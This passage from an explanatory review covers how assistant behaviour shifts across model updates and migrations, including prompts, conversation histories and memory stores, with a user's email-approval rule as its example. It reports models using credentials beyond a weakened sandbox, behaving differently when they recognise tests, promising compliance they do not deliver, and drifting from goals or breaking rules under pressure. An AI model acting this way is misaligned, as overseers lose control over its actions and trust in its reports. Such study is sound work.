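Yu and colleagues also counted the correct grades that each update lost. They describe some of these rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the numbers fit their own accuracy figures only as shares of all grades. For example, they report a loss of 28.0% for the GPT update with the direct prompt. The older model was right about 58% of the time, and losing 28% of that would lower accuracy by 16 points at most, whereas it actually fell by about 21. Dividing the rates by the older models' accuracy gives figures comparable to Sheng and Lu's:

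| Update | Correct grades lost, direct prompt | Correct grades lost, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | about 11% | 22–26% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 46–50% | 23–30% |

The rubric doubled the losses in the Gemini update and roughly halved them in the GPT update. Yu and colleagues found more generally that rubrics usually made grades less stable in modest updates but reduced the instability in the most disruptive ones. They suggest that a rubric gives a small change in the model more places to alter the result, but that its explicit steps also limit how much grades change when the model's unaided judgement has shifted a lot.

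The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash examine 6,854 cases in which, with the rubric, an older Gemini Flash model had graded a passage correctly and a newer one had not. It attributed 33% of them to the newer model being too strict with marginally relevant passages, and 18% to the newer model giving a score that contradicted its own sound reasoning. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only 50 diagnoses by hand, across both prompts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the models under study.

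Small updates can be fairly safe. With the direct prompt, updating Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 lost 2.3% of all grades, or about 5% of the correct ones. Reverting to an older version can lose more grades than updating. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of all grades, and returning to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8%. Grading passages is very different from following Ruth's rules, but these results are a reason to retest detailed instructions after every update, even a minor one.

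### Safety behaviour shifts too

An update also changes the behaviour that a developer builds in for everyone, sometimes for better and worse at once. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared three OpenAI models in March 2026. They wrote 14 conversations in which a user seeks emotional support, with ten user messages in each, and ran every conversation five times per model. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies on six scales from 1 to 10, including these three:

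| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.115), although users protesting the loss of GPT-4o had said its successors lacked empathy. The newer models were better at recognising danger. They were also more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give.

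Scores in some conversations changed more than the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. GPT-4o's crisis scores also varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, but its advice scores varied less.

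These results need confirmation. The first author's company makes the scoring tool, and no clinicians scored the replies for comparison. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, and o4-mini is a reasoning model, so differences in the results could reflect model size and type as well as generation.

Anthropic's recent models show a much larger change on a test of whether an agent respects a boundary. For the test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's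 standard safety evaluations, according to its *System Card* (2026).

The fall from 39% to 3.1% may also overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 more often recognises tests. In a separate audit, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

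A product's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for side effects on other questions. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so it does not show what a provider's update would do. But a tester who checks a successor only with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when the product runs with less reasoning to save money.

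### Why a developer's norms return and a user's rules do not

Developers have ways of restoring the behaviour they want after each update. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out and explains the values and rules it wants its models to follow. Because Anthropic uses this document in training, it can train a new model on the same norms even if nothing carries over from the old model's weights. The training process also seems to change little between versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the latest system card and those in earlier cards, though a short summary can leave out a great deal.

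Retraining does not guarantee the intended result. Cheema quotes the constitution's line that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. The 43% figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 often falls short of that standard, but Anthropic measures the shortfall and can try again with the next model.

A developer can also enforce norms outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can adjust these safeguards without changing the model's weights. Pogorelec reports that in early tests the safeguards on Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests, and Anthropic says they are as strong as before. Some changes that users attribute to the model may therefore come from changes to its safeguards.

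The new model's training does not include Ruth's email rule, and the developer has no test for it. The rule reaches the new model only as text in the context. Developers train every generation to follow instructions in general, which helps Ruth, but compliance with a particular instruction can still fall sharply between versions, as it did with GPT-4 in 2023.

Ruth cannot learn how likely this is from most research on negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues, Sheng and Lu, and Yu and colleagues all measure correctness against an answer key that is the same for every user, not obedience to one person. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did test obedience, but to formatting requests in the prompt rather than to standing rules from a user's past. A new version could improve on all six benchmarks and still send an email without asking Ruth, or it could hold every email for her approval despite getting wrong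 a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions its predecessor got right.

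## Carrying the same instructions and conversation to a new model

Suppose Ruth moves to a different developer's model and transfers every instruction, saved record and past message word for word. Any change in her assistant's behaviour then comes from how the new model responds to the same text.

### The same rules on three models

Kang and colleagues tested this with the open models GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their tasks came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions in 12 regulated domains. In each task, the agent chooses among several options, only some of which comply with the rules in its instructions. The researchers ran one scenario per domain without pressure and with each of three kinds of pressure. They ran each variant with and without an explicit order to comply, for a total of 96 items.

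Every model received the same external state. It consisted of a persona describing the agent as an assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, and three memories of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager's request to skip a verification step. The models completed the items under four conditions: with this state, with the same state in a fresh session, without the persona and memories, and with an added note about a change of model. Five runs per item gave a total of 5,760.

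The table shows how often each model still complied after a message challenged its first decision. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Compliance with the state | Difference between two sessions | Effect of persona and memories | Effect of the added note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% (95.0 to 98.9) | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.8) | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | −1.4 (−3.5 to 0.7) |
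| DeepSeek | 94.5% (91.7 to 96.9) | +0.2 (−2.9 to 3.1) | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) | −0.6 (−3.5 to 2.1) |
| GLM | 93.8% (91.1 to 96.1) | −0.5 (−3.4 to 2.3) | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) | +1.5 (−1.3 to 4.3) |

Gemma complied 3.3 points more often than GLM (interval 0.7 to 6.2) and 2.5 points more often than DeepSeek (0.1 to 5.3). DeepSeek and GLM differed by 0.7 points (−1.8 to 3.5), which is within the reload variation.

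These differences are small, and the researchers did not adjust for making three comparisons. A standard correction would make the difference between Gemma and GLM borderline significant and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek not significant. The difference between Gemma and GLM looks bigger when counted in violations, though, since replacing Gemma with GLM would raise the share of decisions that break a rule from 2.9% to 6.2%. GLM and DeepSeek may also have broken different rules, which their similar totals would hide.

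### Drift or a plain difference between models?

These figures are differences in compliance between models, although Kang and colleagues present them as drift within one agent and distinguish that from asking which of two models is more compliant. No agent had built up a history with one model before moving to another. All three models started from a file that the researchers had written, so the "drift" from GLM to Gemma is Gemma's compliance minus GLM's. It is +3.3 points in one direction and −3.3 in the other, and the researchers acknowledge that this symmetry follows from the design. Ruth's old assistant wrote many of her records itself, and this experiment does not measure whether a successor handles another model's notes better or worse than its own.

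Adding the persona and memories changed which model complied most often. Gemma complied 91.2% of the time without them, the lowest rate of the three, but had the highest rate with them. GLM's rate hardly changed, so Gemma went from about 3 points below GLM to about 3 points above it. Ruth could therefore pick the wrong successor if she relied on a ranking made without her instructions.

Gemma gained the most, 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply. The memories of resisting pressure may have helped there, but the estimate comes from 120 runs per condition and its interval is 3 to 18 points. The task's rules stayed in the context even without the persona, so the experiment shows what extra emphasis adds when the model can already see a rule. It does not test what happens when a rule is missing.

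### Promises and actions

Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and a separate model rated the strength of its commitment from 1 to 5. Every answer scored 4 or 5, even without the persona, and the averages with the persona were between 4.90 and 4.98. The models then broke rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models always promised to comply, their promises did not help predict which model would. A narrower question, such as asking for the exact policy in a given case, might distinguish between the models better, but the researchers did not try one.

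The gap can be much wider when an instruction concerns how to do a job. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested six leading models on work with a set of 50 files. Under the default framing, the models promised to follow the prescribed process at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow it in every session but never did. The paper attributes this to training that rewards what a model writes without checking what it does. Ruth's email rule is this kind of instruction because it requires her approval before an email is sent. A successor could send a flawless email to the right person without getting that approval.

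Telling the new model that it was still the same agent did not help measurably. In Kang and colleagues' fourth condition, the model received a note that the backend had changed but the agent's identity, values and experience had not, with a request to return to its documented principles if it noticed any drift. None of the three effects in the table is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide enough to hide a benefit of a few points, as large as the differences between the models. The note also did not name any particular rule.

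### Finishing another model's conversation

A conversation contains the old model's answers as well as the user's words. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured what those answers do to a successor. They let model A handle a conversation up to the last turn and had model B write the final answer. They then compared the score with what B achieved when it had written the whole conversation itself:

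Δ<sub>A→B</sub> = score(A, then B) − score(B throughout)

Because B appears on both sides, its general ability cancels out. What remains is the effect of inheriting A's turns.

They ran all combinations of nine models from several companies on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In this version of CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a story, and the last answer is scored by its word overlap with the correct one. Multi-IF conversations have three turns, each of which adds checkable instructions, such as a format, a keyword or a length. A conversation succeeds only if it satisfies all the accumulated instructions, so Multi-IF more closely resembles a user's requests building up over a conversation.

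The effect of a switch ranged from about −8 to +13 percentage points on Multi-IF and stayed within about 4 or 5 points either way on CoQA. Of the 72 possible switches between different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark.

Take the switch from GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 on Multi-IF:

| Who wrote the conversation | Success rate |
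|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano throughout | 33.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout | 42.9% |

Haiku did 7.6 points worse with the inherited turns than when it worked alone (the rounded rates give 7.5), a difference of about 15 of the 200 conversations. A user who switched to Haiku would still have done about 2 points better than by staying with GPT-5-nano, compared with 9.6 points better if Haiku had worked alone.

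Khraishi and colleagues also looked for a way to predict such effects without testing every pair. They modelled each as a sum:

Δ<sub>A→B</sub> = μ + α<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub> + ε<sub>A,B</sub>

Here μ is the average effect of a switch. The prefix influence α<sub>A</sub> is how much A's turns tend to help or harm whichever model follows. The suffix susceptibility β<sub>B</sub> is how much B tends to be helped (positive) or harmed (negative) by turns it did not write. The remaining effect, ε, is specific to the pair. For GPT-5-nano and Haiku, the first three terms add up to a loss of 4.6 points, and ε accounts for another 3.0.

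On pairs left out of the fit, the model explained 74% of the variation on Multi-IF and 70% on CoQA. That is accurate enough to identify risky switches, though the Haiku example shows that its predictions can be far off. Prefix influence was fairly consistent between the two benchmarks (correlation about 0.6), but susceptibility was not (about 0.2). A successor that handles inherited conversations well in one kind of work may therefore handle them badly in another.

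The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano finished conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 46.5%. The researchers suggest that a weaker model continues the orderly format a stronger one has set up. Some of the gain may come from Sonnet's own work, because the score also reflects how well the first model handled the early instructions.

In CoQA, where a model answers a series of questions about a story, a new model sometimes sticks to the old model's wrong answers, although it could check them against the story in its context. Similarly, Ruth might ask about a deadline and get her old assistant's error back, even though the funder's letter is in the same conversation.

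### Habits and broken rules in a long history

These conversations were short and the successor wrote only one turn. With agents that work through a series of linked tasks, a successor can pick up the old model's working habits as well. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied this in shopping, travel planning and web search. They measured each habit by

π = (*v*<sub>X→Y</sub> − *v*<sub>Y</sub>) / (*v*<sub>X</sub> − *v*<sub>Y</sub>),

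where *v*<sub>X</sub> and *v*<sub>Y</sub> are how often the old and new models show the habit with their own histories, and *v*<sub>X→Y</sub> is how often the new model shows it with the old one's history. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the new model matches the old.

When shopping with its own history, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After it inherited the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model completed about 35 percentage points more of its shopping tasks with the larger model's history than with its own. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers compared only runs with identical successes and failures before the swap, so better earlier results do not fully explain it. Removing the models' raw reasoning from the histories also reduced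 the effect. The main commercial models do not expose this reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in a commercial assistant.

In programming tasks, a full record of earlier work also helped more when the stronger model had written it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 take over unfinished work from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the tasks and Opus alone 79.2%. Opus solved 69.2% when it received Haiku's full record, and 72.4% when it received only the files Haiku had edited. When Haiku took over from Opus, it solved 65.6% with the record and 60.9% without it. Ganz and colleagues did not test user constraints, but a user who discards a poor record also discards any rule that appears only there.

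The record of an earlier model's work can weaken a rule that is still in the instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents in a simulated investment fund to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pushed them towards environmental goals. GPT-4o mini drifted towards those goals over 30 steps, but the newer models they tested did not. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

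This result came from a single record of drift, and nearly all the models recovered when the task was set in a simulated emergency room. Still, if Ruth's old assistant sometimes sent email without asking, her conversation history contains examples of what her rule forbids.

Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal in an agent's instructions partway through, while keeping the model and the rest of the record the same. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. If Ruth changes a rule when she migrates, she would be wise to start a new conversation.

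### Wording that suited the old model

Ruth may have reworded her instructions until the old assistant did what she wanted, so the final wording may suit that model better than the next one. The closest evidence comes from automatic prompt optimisation, in which software tries many wordings and keeps those that score best on a particular model.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the other ten. The models judged how a statement relates to a passage, on 400 test items. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. About 10% of individual answers changed, but many of these changes cancelled out in the average. Results also differed by the direction of transfer between models.

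Results were mixed in chess. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, moved puzzle-solving prompts unchanged between models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt that had helped its own model most, written for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy in five of the seven other models. A prompt written for Jev 1.13, a much weaker model, raised it in all seven models it was moved to.

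A prompt tuned for one model can fail badly on another. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested prompts for grammar correction. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 before optimisation and 52.3 with a prompt tuned for it, but only 23.6 with a prompt tuned for Gemini, because it missed many more errors. But *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts usually transfer when software has cut them down to a very short example. Those from Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%.

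None of these experiments used a person's own preferences, and a plain sentence like "keep answers short" is much less specialised than an optimised prompt. The risk is probably greatest for instructions that Ruth lengthened to correct one model's quirks.

### Keep, rewrite or restate

The simplest choice is to keep the existing text and change only what fails a test. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how staff at the software company Tursio run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts behind any failures and repeat until everything passes. They then run a second set of tests to check that the existing workload still runs properly. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that the system's models need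 replacing about once a year, so this work recurs.

Rewriting everything for the new model may improve results, but it may also lose instructions that work. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that revisions driven only by errors can quickly overwrite instructions the prompt depends on. Its method starts from the old prompt and uses feedback on what already works as well as on what fails. Adding detail does not always help. In *APO-DD* (2026), some of the prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma 4 12B than the brief prompt they started from. Ruth should keep her original text and, after a rewrite, rerun every probe, including those that passed before. She should also check that no constraint has become weaker. "Check with me before sending important emails" is easier to read than her old rule, but it permits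 messages that the old rule prohibited.

She can also restate her most important constraints when the new model takes over. Khraishi and colleagues propose a short handoff instruction but did not test one. The wording probably matters. Kang and colleagues' general note about identity had no clear effect, but when Menon and colleagues specified that the agent had to use its entire budget, including money already in stocks, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

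For Ruth, a specific version might read "Do not send any email, including replies and calendar invitations, until I have approved that message." Nobody has measured how well such a restatement protects a user's constraint after a switch, so she would have to test it. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through the new model before relying on it. Ruth would learn the most from replaying those in which the old assistant sent something without asking.

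## Moving a memory store to a new model

A new model also inherits text that the old model wrote. Ruth typed her own instructions, but her assistant chose the wording of its saved notes about her and decided what to leave out. Kang and colleagues' experiment did not establish whether a successor does worse with another model's notes than with its own. Goyal and Ray measured this by having two models write memories of the same histories and then answer questions using each other's memories.

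### Four ways to store one history

They used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each, about facts, changes over time, contradictions, chains of relations and alternative names. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both open and small. Either could serve as the writer or the reader of a memory, and a separate embedder handled the searching. Goyal and Ray compared four formats:

- **Full history.** The reader receives the whole transcript. Storage loses nothing, but every question requires processing all of it.
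- **Retrieved chunks.** The software passes on the eight pieces of transcript, each about 512 characters long, that best match the question.
- **Notes.** The writer summarises the history in free prose, up to 128 KiB, which is roughly 20,000 words.
- **Fixed-schema graph.** The writer records claims with a subject, a relation and a value, and both models use the same list of relations.

Changing the writer can affect only the notes and the graph, because software stores the other two without using the writer. The table shows the share of questions each reader answered correctly.

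| Format | Writer | Llama as reader | Qwen as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | none | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Retrieved chunks | none | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Graph | Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Graph | Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

### Two large effects that cancel out

To measure what survives a move from model A to model B, Goyal and Ray compare B's score on A's memory with its score on memory it wrote itself:

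retained performance (A→B) = (B's score with A's memory − chance) / (B's score with its own memory − chance)

The answers are random codes, so guessing would score practically zero. Llama scores 0.4753 with Qwen's notes and 0.3762 with its own, so its retained performance is 1.26, a gain of 26%. Qwen scores 0.3391 with Llama's notes and 0.4719 with its own, so its retained performance is 0.72, a loss of 28%.

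The average of the two is 0.99, which looks as if the change of writer hardly matters. Goyal and Ray had planned to test this average. Before collecting their main results, they fixed four claims and required each effect to be significantly larger than 5 points:

| Planned claim | Estimate | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes lose retained performance when the writer changes | −1.5 points | No |
| Notes lose more than the graph does | −1.5 points | No |
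| A half-converted search index scores lower than a fully converted one | 7.0 points | Yes |
| Repairing notes from the history works better than repairing them from the notes alone | 8.9 points | Yes |

The negative estimates mean that, on average, inherited notes did slightly better than the reader's own. (They differ from the loss of about 1% implied by the scores above because Goyal and Ray calculated the ratio for each history before averaging.) This average alone would badly mislead a company moving its notes from Llama to Qwen, because it suggests that the move is safe.

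The scores for notes depend mostly on which model wrote them. Llama's notes score 34% to 38% and Qwen's about 47%, whichever model reads them. In an earlier trial with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's took up more space. The large effects therefore seem to come mainly from Llama writing worse notes, and only slightly from incompatibility between the models.

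Retained performance measures a successor against what it could have achieved, but users compare the successor with their old assistant. A user who moved from Llama to Qwen and kept the notes would have seen accuracy fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen is 20 points better when it has the full history.

The graph shows the reverse pattern. Changing its writer made almost no difference, while changing its reader made a difference of 14 points. However, Goyal and Ray built the schema from the event types in their synthetic histories, so it had a place for every fact. Real preferences are less tidy, and a schema with a field for answer length may have nowhere to put "short, except when I'm preparing for the board".

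With newer models, most of a structured memory can survive a change in which model writes it. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of records for each of 20 people and had models derive 48 items from them, such as a contact's employer. After three kinds of switch between Qwen-based models with 9 to 27 billion weights, at least 97% of the correct answers stayed correct.

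Of the 41 failures, 32 involved values computed from the person's own definitions, although only six of the 48 items were of this kind. For example, a person might define an important contact as anyone with a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks. When such values changed, four open models recomputed at most 25% of them correctly, while a program applying the definition got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92% right when it had every relevant record. If Ruth has defined "important contacts", a migration should include her definition as well as the current list of names, and a test of whether the new model can apply the definition.

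### Where the information is lost

To find where answers went wrong, Goyal and Ray asked the questions again with better evidence. They gave the reader the exact stored item it needed, and then the original event. The gain from the stored item is the loss due to retrieval, and the further gain from the original event is the loss due to writing. Any remaining errors count as reading loss. In percentage points:

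| Format | Total loss | Writing | Retrieval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 58.4 | 46.7 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Retrieved chunks | 45.0 | 0.5 | 36.4 | 8.1 |

When memories are stored as notes, 80% of the loss occurs when the notes are written. Chunks preserve the original text almost perfectly, but the search often returned the wrong chunks. Goyal and Ray deliberately used a simple search, and a better one would probably lose less.

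Rewording the notes to suit the new model did not help. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes, and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's. The second test was incomplete because Llama rewrote only 42% of the notes it was supposed to. Llama also dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

Rewriting worked much better in *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They had seven commercial models write evidence for questions that take several steps to answer, and had each model answer from every model's evidence. Models scored higher with their own evidence than with another model's, by 13.7 points on one dataset and 25.9 on another, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. They then trained two small models, one to turn each memory entry into neutral evidence and the other to rephrase it for the model about to read it. With this system, called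 RoMem, models no longer did better with their own evidence, and average scores on the two datasets nearly doubled, from 29.7 to 57.3 and from 38.8 to 75.1.

This may not contradict Goyal and Ray. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the writing model had noted that a film director's birth year was missing. RoMem's rewriter also had the source text, which contained the year, and filled it in. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering lost information, not from better wording. The comparison used only 34 questions per dataset, and RoMem sometimes removed a fact that the reader needed.

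Memories can also contain advice about how to solve problems, and advice depends more on who uses it. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights advice distilled from its own earlier work or from that of a model with 32 billion:

| Memory given to the 7B model | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Its own | 60.0% | 42.7% |
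| The 32B model's | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| MemCollab | 67.0% | 74.4% |

The stronger model's advice was worse than no memory on these two benchmarks, though it helped slightly on two others. This supports Goyal and Ray's point that copying a memory to another model can do harm, but the cause seems to be different. Llama's notes were missing facts, while the 32B model's advice apparently suited its own way of reasoning. MemCollab compares different models' attempts at the same problem and keeps the lessons that separate good attempts from bad ones. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that this method cannot be applied to a single personal fact, such as Ruth's nut allergy, because there are no attempts to compare.

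### A half-converted search index

A company that replaces the embedder along with the model may recompute the embeddings gradually while the assistant stays in use. Goyal and Ray tested the halfway point, with half the chunks embedded using version 1.0 of an embedder and half using version 1.5.

| Index | Correct answers | Gain over the old index |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 42.6% | |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 4.96 points |
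| All new | 54.5% | 11.90 points |

Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepts a mixture of the two without an error, even though comparisons across versions are unreliable. The search still returns eight chunks, with no indication to the reader that a better one exists.

Comparing accuracy before and after the upgrade would also miss the problem, because the half-converted index scores higher than the old one. The upgrade looks like a modest success even though it has lost nearly 60% of the possible gain. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching only when it is complete. If the company must run both indexes for a while, it should keep them separate and search each with its own embedder.

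Companies with very large collections have another option. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, keeps the old index and translates each new question into the old embedder's numbers. If *f*<sub>old</sub> and *f*<sub>new</sub> are the two embedders, the method trains a small function *g* so that

*g*(*f*<sub>new</sub>(*text*)) ≈ *f*<sub>old</sub>(*text*).

Training minimises the average squared difference between the two sides over 20,000 texts. On collections of a million texts, the translated searches found 95% to 99% as many of the correct top ten results as a full conversion would have. When the old embedder was of a much older type, the best version found only 71.5% as many. Translation can delay a full conversion, but for one person's memory a full conversion is simpler, and it cost about 1.3 cents per history in Goyal and Ray's experiment.

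### Repair needs the original history

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the memories after a move. They counted a repair as successful if the new model then reached 90% of the score it got with memory built for it from scratch.

When the repairing model had only the old notes, it failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the original history, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of 76 cents. Llama succeeded for none because it hit its output limit every time, though a higher limit might have changed that. In the main experiment, however, Llama had already done better with the inherited notes than with its own, so keeping them unchanged would probably have been better. Repairs to the structured formats were cheaper and more reliable. Recomputing the embeddings worked in all 96 cases, as did rebuilding the graph at the 90% target.

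The original also matters when a note is wrong. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The model accepts a false subtotal of $27 for the pens and saves a note that the total is $55. If someone later points out that the subtotal is wrong, a model with only the note cannot work out the right total, however capable it is. Four of the eight models tested repeated the wrong figure, although they declined to answer when they had no memory. The models could recover when a note of the same length kept the items and prices instead of the total.

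A summary that made Ruth's email approvals broader than she intended could do similar damage. She can restate her rule, but only if she notices the change. She or the successor could check the summary against her original message.

Newer systems can keep notes together with the original conversations. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model write linked documents in which each statement points to its source conversation, which the model reading the documents could open. They tested three writer models with four reader models on 1,540 questions about long conversations. All 12 combinations scored between 90.1% and 93.3%, a far smaller spread than Goyal and Ray found for notes.

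In a separate test with GPT-6 Luna, removing the original conversations lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 80.3%, while removing the written documents lowered it only to 86.0%. Access to the original conversations probably explains part of the stability, but these models are also much newer than Goyal and Ray's. The results also depend on a language model's marking of the answers.

### What keeping the history costs

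A year of Ruth's chats contains far more than her assistant needs, including health details and things other people told her in confidence. Anyone who gets into the archive can read all of it. If policy allows a company to keep the history, Goyal and Ray recommend storing an encrypted copy with restricted access and a deletion schedule.

Deleting the history does not delete what a model has already copied from it. Xu and colleagues removed records from simulated lives and tested whether memory systems stopped using them. A system that never rechecked its entries gave the right response for only 10% of the affected facts, excluding values based on personal definitions. One that rechecked entries whenever their sources changed got 68% right. If Ruth asks for a conversation to be deleted, the company also has to find and delete the notes made from it.

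A compromise is to keep only the original passages behind the items that must survive. For Ruth, these are a few sentences about her answers, her allergy, her email rule and Friday's draft. Kwon's results suggest that this works when the source is short and easy to identify, but nobody has tested it in a migration. It would not preserve anything she forgot to list.

### Remembering a rule and following it

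Goyal and Ray asked direct questions about facts, so their results show whether a fact reaches the reader, not whether the reader follows a stored preference without being reminded of it. Reading caused only 8 points of loss in their tests, but it could cause much more for Ruth's email rule, since models often break rules that are in their context. The share of the loss due to writing may also differ, because a model summarising a conversation might keep standing rules that sound important, or drop them because the user mentioned them only once.

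Recall tests can miss the loss of a rule. Fu and colleagues' system puts long-term preferences and standing requirements on a page that the model always receives. Removing that page left accuracy unchanged at 89.0%, because the benchmark has hardly any questions about standing instructions. A new model could therefore get the same score even if the migration stopped showing it Ruth's rule.

### The order of a safe migration

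Changing memory software can also lose information. *memorywire* (2026) finds that common memory frameworks have no shared format, so moving between them takes a custom program and can lose fields. Letta, for example, offers only a list of tags for structured details, so a rule's date and source could disappear even if its text survives. Xu and colleagues exported a memory with and without the records that link each item to what it depends on. The copy with the links worked as well as the original, but the copy without them detected no later changes.

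The evidence supports doing the work in this order:

1. **Save the originals.** Before changing anything, copy the old store and keep the history, or at least the passages behind each constraint and commitment. Record which writer, prompt, schema and embedder produced the store.
2. **Move the rules out of the notes.** Put constraints in the user's own words into instructions or fixed fields, and check them against the original messages.
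3. **Test the old store with the new model.** For a sample of users, also have the new model write its own memory from the history. Keep whichever store works better, and test every direction of a move separately.
4. **Convert the whole search index.** Build it separately, check that it finds the right passages, and then switch all searches at once.
5. **Locate each failure.** Give the new model the stored item and then the original passage. If only the passage helps, fix the notes. If the stored item is enough, fix the search. If neither helps, the problem is the model or its instructions.
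6. **Repair from the originals.** Try the repair on a few histories with the model that will do it, and make sure it can finish within its output limit. Leave notes that already work alone.
7. **Test behaviour before approving the move.** Run the full set of probes, not just the 20-probe check, and score constraints separately.
8. **Delete the old copies on schedule.** Keep them until the new store has passed and the period for switching back is over, then delete the history and any notes that no longer have a purpose.

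## Taking memories from one company's assistant to another's

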